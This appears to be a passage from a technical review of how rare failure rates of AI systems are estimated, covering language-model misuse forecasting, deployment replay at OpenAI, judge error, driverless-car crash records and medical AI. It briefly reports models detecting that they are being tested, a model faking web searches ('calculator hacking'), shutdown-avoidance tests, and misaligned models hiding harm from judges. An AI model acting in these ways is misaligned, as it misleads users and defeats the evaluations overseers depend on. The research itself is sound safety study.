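Angell and colleagues instead use importance sampling, drawing answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model. They make harmful answers more common by adding a vector to the model's internal activations. With 500 draws, they can estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000. At that probability, 500 plain draws would have only a 5% chance of containing a harmful answer. Across their tests, importance sampling matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer draws.

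The check on the harmful-answer estimates used 10,000 plain draws per question and left out questions for which those draws contained no harmful answer. When the probability of a harmful answer is one in 10,000, such a check rests on about one harmful answer. Much smaller estimates, such as 5 in a trillion for one question put to Phi-4, have no independent confirmation. The method also requires the model's weights, which outside testers seldom have for commercial models.

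### From a thousand prompts to a hundred thousand

A tester may know the elicitation probability of every prompt in a test set, but users will send many more prompts, and the most dangerous of these will probably be worse than any in the test. Jones and colleagues forecast how much worse, assuming that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution.

They first convert each elicitation probability into a score, $\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises as $p$ rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives a reason to expect a simple pattern among the highest scores. Far enough into the tail, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a score should fall along a straight line:

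$$\ln P[\text{score}>\psi]\approx a\psi+b,\qquad a<0.$$

They fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend the line. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds. Setting the share on the left to $1/n$ gives

$$-\ln Q(n)=e^{b/a}\,n^{1/a},$$

so every tenfold increase in $n$ multiplies $-\ln Q(n)$ by the same factor, which is less than 1.

In an invented example, one test prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 has a probability above $10^{-4}$. Making the prompts ten times rarer multiplies the exponent by two thirds. If that pattern continues, the exponent goes from −4 to −2.67 and then to −1.78, so one prompt in 100,000 should get a harmful answer more than about 1.7% of the time. If the tester had measured $10^{-3.5}$ instead of $10^{-4}$ for the top prompt in 1,000, the forecast would have been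 6.4%. Small differences in the measured probabilities of a few extreme prompts can therefore change the forecast considerably.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a language model wrote 100,000 requests. They used between 100 and 1,000 of these as the test set and much larger samples as the simulated deployment. To save computing time, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence or of a revealing keyword within it. They compared their method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The errors in the table are average differences in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

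| Quantity forecast | Extreme-value method | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability among the deployment prompts | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts with an elicitation probability above a threshold | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, one answer per prompt (from 1,000 test prompts) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The chance of getting at least one harmful answer across many prompts can be large even when no single prompt is likely to elicit one. If each of 100,000 prompts has a one in 100,000 chance of eliciting a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 63%.

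An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, which makes the forecasts a poor basis for a safety limit, though many individual forecasts were much better. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of their forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten, as were 86% of their misuse forecasts when they extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000. If the 72% and the 1.7 cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by an average factor of more than 3,000. Underestimates give false reassurance, and the extreme-value method underestimated the highest probability in 34% of cases, while the bell curve did so in 72%.

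In a smaller test that came closer to real use, the researchers drew at least 100 answers per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a keyword. Forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5, and 75% of them were right about whether that probability would exceed one half. The researchers also gave a model thousands of system prompts (standing instructions from a developer) and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice were off by 0.05 on average.

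In every test, the "deployment" was a larger sample from the same source as the test set, at most about 1,000 times the size. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when users change their prompts, and they point out that attackers adapt. They also warn that optimising a prompt to produce a failure can find cases too rare to ever occur in use, and can miss other failures. Their forecast avoids the problem of overly rare cases only if the test prompts are a fair sample of real ones. A forecast based on a thousand requests for poison recipes would apply to a larger set of such requests, but not to a chatbot that mostly corrects essays.

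### Low probability estimation

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, had already given the general problem a name, low probability estimation. The task is to estimate

$$P_{x\sim\mathcal D}\big[C(M(x))=1\big]$$

for a model $M$, a stated distribution of inputs $\mathcal D$ and a yes-or-no property $C$ of the output, when the probability is too small to measure by random sampling. Their models always returned the likeliest token, so all the chance came from the prompt.

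They used transformers with one, two or four layers, which are tiny by current standards, and eight artificial prompt distributions in which every token is independent of the others. One produced random hexadecimal characters and another a jumble of English words. The "failure" was simply that the model's next token would be one particular token. They chose target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, according to 4.3 billion random prompts, and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model. (At one in a billion, the reference value depends on about four occurrences, so it is rough too.)

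Importance sampling was the most accurate method, but it has to search for prompts that produce the rare output, and adversarial training depends on the same search. Wu and Hilton also tried a method without this search, called quadratic logit decomposition. It runs the model on random prompts, splits each internal state into two parts, and recombines parts from different prompts as if they were independent. The 65,536 prompts then yield 4.3 billion artificial states, some of which may produce the rare token even if none of the prompts did. The method was less accurate than importance sampling but more accurate than plain sampling.

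Which method is best also depends on how a tester scores the errors. Wu and Hilton scored an estimate $\hat\mu$ of a true probability $\mu$ by the Itakura–Saito loss,

$$\frac{\mu}{\hat\mu}-\ln\frac{\mu}{\hat\mu}-1,$$

which is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. An estimate of zero gives an infinite loss. They therefore adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice.

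Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, introduced a loss that stays finite at zero and has an adjustable penalty for underestimates. Like the older loss, it gives the best score to the true probability, so deliberately exaggerating an estimate does not improve its score. They also proposed an estimator, a form of multilevel splitting that works on the model's internal states instead of its prompts.

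When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, the new estimator beat all older methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, quadratic logit decomposition did best, because it tends to overestimate. A tester who wants to avoid false reassurance might reasonably choose it even though it is less accurate. Both importance sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens.

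### Rare behaviour under artificial prompts

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, extended this kind of estimate to much larger models, including two commercial ones they could access only through prompts. Their method, RARETRAP, draws 200 Gaussian random numbers and uses the vocabulary of another model, called the surrogate, to convert them into a string of 40 tokens that need not make sense. Multilevel splitting then estimates how often such strings cause extreme answers.

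They studied two faults that waste computing power: answers of at least 20,000 tokens, and answers that consist almost entirely of repetition. The probability depends heavily on the surrogate. For very long answers, the results included these:

| Model tested | The model itself as surrogate | Qwen3-0.6B as surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 54.5% | 0.93% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 30.5% | 1.8% |
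| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 1.9% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.33% | 0.39% |

Nemotron has by far the highest failure rate of the four models in one column and the second lowest in the other. Both columns can be accurate because they give probabilities under different prompt distributions. With Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate, GPT-5.4 exceeded 20,000 tokens on about 1.3% of prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on about 0.03%, each at a high reasoning-effort setting.

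Eshra and colleagues compared RARETRAP with plain sampling in four configurations, and the average of repeated RARETRAP runs agreed with plain sampling in all four. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities in those comparisons and say that much smaller estimates remain unvalidated. They also say that the results are reference measures under a fixed distribution, not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. That distribution consists of strings of 40 random tokens, which few users would send to a chatbot.

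### Adversarial scores compared with other failure rates

Direct comparisons are rarer for language models than for image classifiers. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to block story continuations in which somebody gets hurt, then retrained it on failures that people had found by deliberate search. Retraining roughly doubled the time contractors needed to find a new failure, from 13 to 26 minutes with a software tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. Performance on ordinary continuations did not change, but it had little room to improve, because only about 0.003% of the continuations that passed the original filter were unsafe, near the limit of what the researchers could measure.

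Yang, Tab and colleagues (2024), in *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models*, looked for a correlation between accuracy on adversarial text and accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of text. They tested three models with and without two defences that rewrite or check the prompt before the model answers. The adversarial text included deliberate misspellings and substituted words, and the unfamiliar text consisted of product reviews and medical cases. The correlation was close to zero for Llama-2-7b, negative for Llama-2-13b and positive for Mixtral-8x7b.

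This is weak evidence that the relationship differs between models. The "correlation" is the slope of a line through results for three or four versions of each model. Yang and colleagues first rescaled each benchmark so that its lowest score became 0 and its highest became 1, which makes a trivial difference on one benchmark count as much as a large one on another. The negative result also depends heavily on a single defence, which lowered Llama-2-13b's accuracy on one adversarial test from 77% to 58% but raised it on the product reviews from 76% to 81%. They acknowledge that this one benchmark strongly affected their conclusion.

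### Replaying real conversations

A company that already runs a chatbot can sample real prompts instead of inventing a distribution. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. They removed identifying details from conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model checked each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as forbidden sexual content or deceiving the user about the use of a tool. After the release, they ran the same checks on real conversations to see how well the simulation had predicted the new model's behaviour.

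Challenging Prompts, an existing OpenAI test, is an adversarial selection of real user prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. For kinds of misbehaviour whose real frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, its scores correctly predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, barely better than chance. The replayed conversations correctly predicted the direction 92% of the time on the same categories.

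Williams and colleagues also tried to convert the adversarial scores into rates. For each category of forbidden content, they fitted a line relating the logarithm of the score to the logarithm of the real rate in earlier models, then used it to predict the rate for GPT-5.4. Few engineers would have this much information for such a conversion, yet the replayed conversations still gave the better forecast in six of nine categories. With so few categories, that advantage is barely statistically significant ($p=0.047$).

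Assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as the previous model takes much less work than replaying conversations, and was about as accurate on average. Replay was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, and in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. An old rate from real use may therefore be more useful than a new adversarial score when a model changes little, but it cannot predict a change.

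The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. The forecast from replayed conversations was 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the large errors came from differences between the replay software and the real service. Williams and colleagues calculate that without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

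Replay also measures very rare failures poorly. By the $3/n$ rule, a million conversations without a failure show only that the rate is below about three in a million. Williams and colleagues suggest a form of importance sampling for such failures. An adversarial search could help choose where to sample, as PGD did for pictures. The sample left out business customers, programmers who use the models through their own software, and conversations with file attachments, so the rates may not hold for them.

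Researchers outside the company have no access to these conversations. When Williams and colleagues instead replayed WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. With WildChat, they still predicted correctly 64% of the time which of two models would misbehave more.

Adversarial tests of language models also have a problem that image tests do not, because the model may detect that it is being tested. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts as tests or real conversations, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of conventional tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. In some alignment tests, the model's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test in more than a quarter of cases. If detecting a test changes the model's answers, the failure rate in the test would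 be wrong even for users who sent exactly the same requests.

### When the judge is wrong

Someone has to decide which answers count as failures. With thousands or millions of answers, that is usually another language model, called a judge. If the true failure rate is $\mu$, the judge catches a share $s$ of the failures, and it wrongly flags a share $f$ of the good answers, then the reported rate is

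$$r=s\mu+f(1-\mu).$$

When failures are rare, the second term can be much larger than the first. In this invented example, a judge catches 80% of harmful answers and wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000. It assesses a million answers to ordinary prompts and 1,000 to adversarial ones.

| | Ordinary prompts | Adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmful answers | 100 | 300 |
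| Harmful answers flagged | 80 | 240 |
| Harmless answers flagged | 1,000 | 1 |
| True failure rate | 0.01% | 30% |
| Reported failure rate | 0.108% | 24% |

Nearly every flagged answer to the adversarial prompts is harmful, and the reported rate is somewhat low. On the ordinary prompts, only 7% of flagged answers are harmful, and the reported rate is 11 times too high. A developer who had checked the judge only on adversarial prompts would have no reason to suspect this. If the next version of the model gave half as many harmful answers, the judge would flag 1,040 answers instead of 1,080, a drop that would look like noise.

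The tester can solve the equation for $\mu$, but only with a precise value of $f$. If the judge wrongly flagged 10 of 10,000 harmless answers in a trial, the 95% confidence interval for $f$ runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%, and the corrected failure rate could be anything from zero to about 0.075%. Having people read the 1,080 flagged answers works better because it removes the false alarms. But the 20 harmful answers that the judge missed remain among nearly a million unflagged answers, and estimating their number is another rare-event problem.

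Angell and colleagues' method samples efficiently, but it estimates only the probability that the judge will flag an answer. A harmless answer that the judge wrongly flags counts as a failure however many samples they draw. They acknowledge that judges are fallible and add that a sufficiently capable misaligned model might hide harmful behaviour from a judge. The keyword count in Jones and colleagues' test of Claude 3.5 Haiku could also include an answer that used the keyword only in a warning. Eshra and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing faults that a program can measure directly, such as the length of an answer.

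In the OpenAI study, the same judges assessed the replayed and the real conversations. OpenAI had validated the judges earlier, but any constant bias would affect both the forecast and the rate measured in real conversations, so close agreement between them does not show that either is correct. If a judge wrongly flagged 20 replies in 100,000, the errors would barely change the result of an adversarial test in which a third of the answers were harmful, but they could account for more than half of a reported rate of 35 per 100,000 in real conversations.

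## Road tests and field records of deployed systems

People can identify a car crash without a language model, and police forces and insurers already keep records of crashes. The error rate of a driverless car is still difficult to measure because serious crashes are so rare that a fleet must drive an enormous distance before there are enough of them to count.

### How far a car must drive

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, worked out that distance for RAND, an American research institute. In 2013, crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people for every 100 million miles driven. The calculation is the one behind the $3/n$ rule, with miles in place of noisy pictures. To show with confidence $C$ that a car's probability of a fatal failure in any one mile is no higher than $F$, the car must drive

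$$n=\frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-F)}$$

miles without a fatal failure. For $C=0.95$ and $F=1.09\times10^{-8}$, this is about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. If the test allowed for one death, the distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

The other distances in the table allow for failures during the test. All are for 95% confidence.

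| What the test should establish | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate, with no failures during the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is below the human rate, for a car that is 20% safer | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

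Estimating a failure rate to within 20% requires observing $(1.96/0.2)^2\approx96$ failures, however rare they are. At the human rate, 96 deaths would take 8.8 billion miles of driving. The mileage in the last row gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, while 5 billion miles would give it only a 50% chance.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. They call even their estimates of the required test distances optimistic, because the calculation treats the human death rate as fixed and exactly known. That rate was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994, and *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues) puts it at 1.20 for 2024. At the 2024 rate, the required failure-free distance would be about 250 million miles.

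### The record of a driverless fleet

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver in five American urban areas. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports a total of 170.7 million miles in four of those areas by the end of 2025, so the fleet added more than 90 million miles in six months.

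Waymo publishes its crash rates next to those of human drivers. The crash counts in the table are approximations derived from the published percentages and differences. The ranges are exact 95% Poisson intervals for the number of Waymo crashes, with the human rate taken as known.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo crashes | Expected for human drivers | Rate per million miles, Waymo and human | Reduction | 95% range |
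|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 and 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 and 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.01 and 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The ranges cover only chance variation in the number of Waymo crashes. Errors in the comparison could matter more, especially for serious injuries. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report confirms it, and leaves out crashes whose reports it has not yet obtained. Only three have been confirmed, so three more would double the rate, though it would still be far below the human rate.

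The comparison group is all passenger vehicles on surface streets in the same counties. Waymo weights the human crash rate toward the areas where its own cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes not reported to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction about 74%. Waymo acknowledges that it cannot adjust for time of day, because nobody publishes human mileage by the hour.

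The human crash rate used as a benchmark depends heavily on where the cars drive. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco, but 1.95 in Phoenix. Scanlon and colleagues, who all work for Waymo, describe an analysis of how a fleet's driving patterns changed as its San Francisco service grew. During early testing, the cars drove in areas where human drivers crash less often than the county average. After the commercial launch, they drove more in dense districts, and the expected human crash rate for the same routes was over 30% above the county average. Comparing the cars with the unadjusted county rate would have overstated their safety relative to human drivers in the first period and understated it in the second.

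Insurance claims can be used to check safety without relying on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* summarises a comparison covering 25.3 million Waymo miles. Property-damage claims were 88% less frequent than for human drivers in general, and bodily-injury claims were 92% less frequent. Compared with drivers of the newest cars, which have modern safety systems, the claims were 86% and 90% less frequent, respectively. Waymo collaborated with the insurer Swiss Re on the comparison, so it is not fully independent.

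It is not yet clear from the record whether the fleet causes fewer deaths. The 250 million miles calculated above are enough only if nobody dies, so the fleet's 271 million may not be sufficient, and the national death rate includes freeways. Waymo combines deaths with serious injuries because, it says, it has too few miles to compare deaths statistically.

The driving record also combines every version of the software since the service began. If a new version makes a new kind of mistake, the miles driven by older versions can't show how often it happens, but waiting for another 250 million miles before each update would be impractical.

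A crash rate also doesn't measure how often a learned model is wrong. Waymo includes crashes regardless of fault, so a stationary car hit by another driver adds to the count. Its image classifier may mislabel an object thousands of times without causing a crash, because another sensor corrects the mistake or the object is out of the car's path. Breaking crashes down by type doesn't measure the car's vision errors either. The injury crashes included 88 front-to-rear collisions between vehicles, only 48% fewer than expected for human drivers, while crashes at intersections were down by 96%.

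Outsiders cannot calculate even a crash rate for other companies. The US road safety regulator requires operators to report crashes but not mileage, and Scanlon and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that only one company had released enough data for a rigorous analysis. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage, so it covers every company that files reports. But the mix would stay the same if a company halved its crashes of every type.

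### Crash rates from adversarial traffic

An adversarial test can yield a crash rate if the adversary chooses its actions at random with known probabilities. Feng, Sun and colleagues trained simulated drivers to provoke crashes with the car under test, then used importance weights to estimate how often the car would crash in ordinary traffic (*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, 2023).

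The method starts from a model of ordinary traffic. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) describes a test drive as a sequence $x=(s_0,a_0,s_1,a_1,\dots,s_T)$, where $s_t$ is the position and movement of all the vehicles at time $t$, and $a_t$ is what the surrounding drivers do next. Recordings of real driving supply the probability $p(x)$ of each sequence. The crash rate is then

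$$\mu=\mathbb E_{x\sim p}\big[\mathbf 1[x\in F]\big],$$

where $F$ is the set of drives that end in a crash between the tested car and another vehicle.

Drawing entire drives from a more dangerous distribution $q$ would work badly. A drive contains thousands of actions, and multiplying thousands of probability ratios produces weights that vary wildly. *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) explains the remedy. The surrounding drivers behave normally except at a few critical moments, when the test draws their actions from a distribution that favours dangerous ones. At all other moments $p$ and $q$ are equal and their ratio is 1, so the weight of a drive is only

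$$\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}=\prod_{t\ \text{critical}}\frac{p(a_t\mid s_t)}{q(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

Feng and colleagues apply the same idea to training. According to Mcity, the University of Michigan's centre for testing automated vehicles, they remove the long stretches of responsible driving and keep the dangerous moments, such as another driver running a red light. The networks that control the surrounding cars learn only from those moments.

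In an invented example, another car cuts in dangerously on one ordinary drive in 10,000, and the tested car fails to avoid a collision in 1% of these cases. Its true crash rate is therefore one in a million drives. The test makes the other car cut in on half of all drives, so each drive with a cut-in has a weight of 1/5,000. In 20,000 test drives there are 10,000 dangerous cut-ins and about 100 crashes. The estimated crash rate is $100\times\frac{1}{5{,}000}\div20{,}000$, or one in a million. Without the weights, the estimate would be 0.5%, which is 5,000 times too high. Simulating ordinary traffic would take 100 million drives to produce 100 crashes.

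Feng and colleagues report that their method needed between 1,000 and 100,000 times fewer tests than plain simulation of ordinary traffic, and that its estimates remained unbiased. They checked this in simulation by also running the tested car in ordinary traffic until enough crashes had occurred, and the two crash rates agreed. They then tested a real car running Autoware, an open-source driving program, on a highway track and an urban one. They could not check the track results the same way, because the car would have had to drive too far.

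Agreement with plain simulation shows that the weights are right, but both methods use the same model of traffic. If drivers in another city cut in three times as often, the true crash rate in the example is three in a million, but both methods will still give one in a million. An engineer who learns the new frequency can recalculate the weights. But if drivers there do something to which the model assigns zero probability, such as reversing down a slip road, the test will never include it, so recalculating the weights cannot correct the estimate.

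The test also leaves out many perception errors. The surrounding cars on the track exist only in software, where a camera cannot see them, so the test presumably passes their positions directly to the driving program. Low sun or a dirty lens would then not affect the result. The estimated rate covers the car's decisions in traffic, and measuring its vision errors would require a separate test.

### Two medical systems in ordinary use

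Ordinary conditions in hospitals and clinics can make a good model fail, even with no attacker altering the images. In earlier tests, Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina was about as accurate as specialists. Beede and colleagues followed its introduction at 11 Thai clinics in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2020). In the first six months, the system rejected 21% of 1,838 photographs as too poor in quality to grade.

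Many clinics could not darken the room where nurses took the photographs, and poor lighting was a common reason for bad pictures. The system had to refer patients with rejected photographs to a specialist, even when a nurse could see no sign of disease. A test on clear photographs would include none of these cases, and neither would a PGD test, which starts from pictures the model has already accepted and labelled correctly.

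In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong and colleagues tested a model sold by the health-records company Epic. The model warns staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers compared its warnings with what happened during 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital.

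| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 843 | 6,128 |
| No warning | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and 88% of its warnings were false alarms. Its area under the curve was 0.63, while the developer had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83. This measure is the probability that the model scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, so guessing would give 0.5.

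Even with complete records, a single deployment error rate can be misleading. The sepsis model was wrong about 7,837 of the 38,455 hospital stays, or 20%. If it had never given a warning, it would have been wrong about only 6.6%, because few patients develop sepsis. A hospital therefore needs separate rates for missed cases and false alarms, and has to judge how much worse one is than the other.

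### How often attackers turn up

An adversarial test is directly relevant to the deployment error rate if attacks are frequent, because the rate then includes the errors that attackers cause. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that attacks are infrequent in most applications and that most companies have no immediate need for robust models. They estimate that robust training can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary training. It also usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. In their example, an ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of its inputs are attacks. A robust model would have to be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using, even if it resisted every attack and took no extra computing to train. If robust training lowered accuracy by 7.9 points, as Bunzel found on CIFAR-10,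 attacks would have to make up about 8% of inputs for it to be worthwhile.

This calculation assumes that an attack costs the company no more than an ordinary mistake, but Raff and colleagues point out that it can cost far more. A bank can often recover money from an honest borrower whose loan it approved by mistake, but seldom from a criminal who has moved the money abroad.

The 1% is also an assumption, and they have no measured frequency to replace it. They rated the likelihood of each kind of attack, such as "low" or "medium", using their own judgement. Their strongest argument is that criminals usually have easier methods. Someone who can break into a hospital's computers to alter a scan could simply change the diagnosis in the patient's record. People who write malicious software can hide it from virus scanners with widely available packing tools, without calculating any gradients.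 Attackers who lack full knowledge of the model also do much worse. In one realistic evaluation that they cite, such attacks succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for an attacker with full knowledge.

Raff and colleagues then reviewed eight well-known cases, most of them from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Academics had carried out several of the attacks as research, and security researchers had reported others to the companies. Only one case demonstrably involved criminals using machine learning to defraud a working system. They fooled a Chinese tax office's face recognition with stolen photographs and deepfakes, and obtained 77 million dollars through false invoices. Robust accuracy within a budget of 8/255 would have been of little use in assessing the risk of this fraud, because a deepfake is not a small change to a correctly classified picture.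 Raff and colleagues suggest that fingerprints or registration in person would have been a better defence.

The eight cases can't be used to estimate an attack rate, because nobody knows how many attacks went unreported or how many inputs the systems handled. Criminals don't report their successful attacks, and few companies look for them. In a survey of 28 companies that Raff and colleagues cite, only 6 were ready to assign staff to building robust models. The selection also excludes attacks that people carried out by hand, such as when Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to write racist messages. None of the eight cases involves persuading a chatbot to answer a forbidden request, which requires only typing.

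Attack rates can also change after a model is installed. Raff and colleagues concede that as a company improves its other security, the model will eventually become the easiest thing to attack, and they recommend long-term plans for robustness. They make immediate exceptions for governments, banks and companies whose models many customers build on. They also consider robust methods among the few workable defences for virus scanners, because anyone can buy a scanner and study it at home. Most of this does not affect Carlini and colleagues' case for adversarial testing, since they also recommend it for finding rare failures that nobody causes on purpose.

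A company can partly measure how often its own model is attacked. Raff and colleagues recommend that experts check a random sample of the model's predictions to set an upper limit on the share that result from attacks. If they find no attacks in 3,000 predictions, the share is probably below 0.1%. This works only if the experts can recognise an attack, and a change of a few brightness steps is designed to escape notice.

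### Adversarial scores and later errors of the same system

The most direct evidence would come from systems with both an adversarial score before release and a measured error rate afterwards. Williams and colleagues' study of ChatGPT makes this comparison, and adversarial scores predicted the direction of large changes in real misbehaviour barely better than chance. But the study covers only a few related models from one company.

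The driving and medical records described above do not include an attack result for the same model. Waymo has published a similar test, using deliberately difficult situations. It reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own car in each driver's place. The car avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The later 95% fall in serious-injury crashes fits these results, but nobody could have calculated it from them. The reconstructions contain only situations in which human drivers crashed, so they cannot be used to estimate how often the software crashes where a person would not.

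## Assumptions that turn an adversarial result into an error rate

A proof of robustness gives an upper bound on a model's error rate in deployment if the size of the disturbances there is also known. This bound is usually too high to be useful, and it rests on several assumptions that an engineer would have to justify separately.

### A bound for any model

Let $x$ be an input as it would be without any disturbance, $y$ its correct label, and $\delta$ the change it undergoes before it reaches the model, for example from sensor noise. Let $\mathcal D$ be the distribution of inputs in use and $p(\delta\mid x)$ the distribution of changes to the input $x$. The deployment error rate is then an average over both:

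$$R=\mathbb E_{x\sim\mathcal D}\;P_{\delta\sim p(\cdot\mid x)}\big[f(x+\delta)\neq y\big].$$

Suppose a tester has proved for a share $c$ of the inputs, known as the certified accuracy, that the model returns the correct label everywhere within a distance $\varepsilon$. The model can then err only if the input lacks such a proof or the change is larger than $\varepsilon$. The chance that at least one of these happens is at most the sum of their separate chances, so

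$$R\;\le\;(1-c)+P\big[\|\delta\|>\varepsilon\big].$$

If the certified accuracy is 70% and 2% of real changes exceed $\varepsilon$, the error rate is at most $30\%+2\%=32\%$. This bound is correct but not very useful for a model that errs 6% of the time, because the same proofs are consistent with an error rate of 0.1% or 30%. To show that the error rate is at most 6%, the tester would need a certified accuracy of 96%, and to show that it is below one in a million, the tester would need the two terms to sum to less than one in a million.

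A larger $\varepsilon$ makes a real change less likely to exceed the budget, but it also lowers the certified accuracy. A tester can calculate the sum for several budgets and keep the lowest. There is no corresponding lower limit on $R$, because an attack could succeed on every input while $R$ stayed close to zero.

Fog makes the bound useless. Light fog that blends 20% white into each pixel brightens a black pixel by 51 steps (out of 255) and a mid-grey one by about 25. An $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 allows a change of only 8 steps, so practically every foggy picture exceeds it and the bound is above 100%. A new camera has the same effect. If it shifts the picture sideways by one pixel, values along a sharp black-and-white edge change by up to 255 steps. If it photographs the scene from another angle, there is no undisturbed original from which to measure $\delta$.

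When the disturbance is Gaussian noise, the isoperimetric inequality gives a much lower limit from proofs around noisy copies. For other disturbances, the engineer has only the sum above, and it is valid only under these assumptions:

- The tested inputs represent use.
- The budget covers real perturbations, apart from a known share.
- The correct label survives the change.
- The tester has proved robustness, and not merely failed to find an attack.
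- Conditions stay as they were during the test.

To get from the model's errors to accidents or other harm, the engineer must also know which errors make the whole system fail.

### Representative inputs and stable conditions

A test set may contain the right kinds of input in the wrong proportions. Suppose the recycling plant's engineers can certify 75% of the photographs of clean bottles and 25% of the photographs of dirty ones. Certified accuracy is 70% on their test set, where 10% of the bottles are dirty, but 60% on the conveyor belt, where 30% are dirty. The upper limit on the error rate therefore rises from 32% to 42%.

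Training data often differ from the data a model receives in use, because developers usually collect balanced amounts for each class so that the model does well on all of them. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) identify this as a weakness of their own assumption, in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, that the available data represent use.

The operational profile is harder to establish for a language model because it has to include users' intentions, languages, expertise and documents. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. A user who asks nine questions of the first kind for every one of the second would get 87% correct answers, and a user with the opposite mix would get 59%. Records of past use would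 help, but they may contain few examples of important tasks, and user feedback may be selective.

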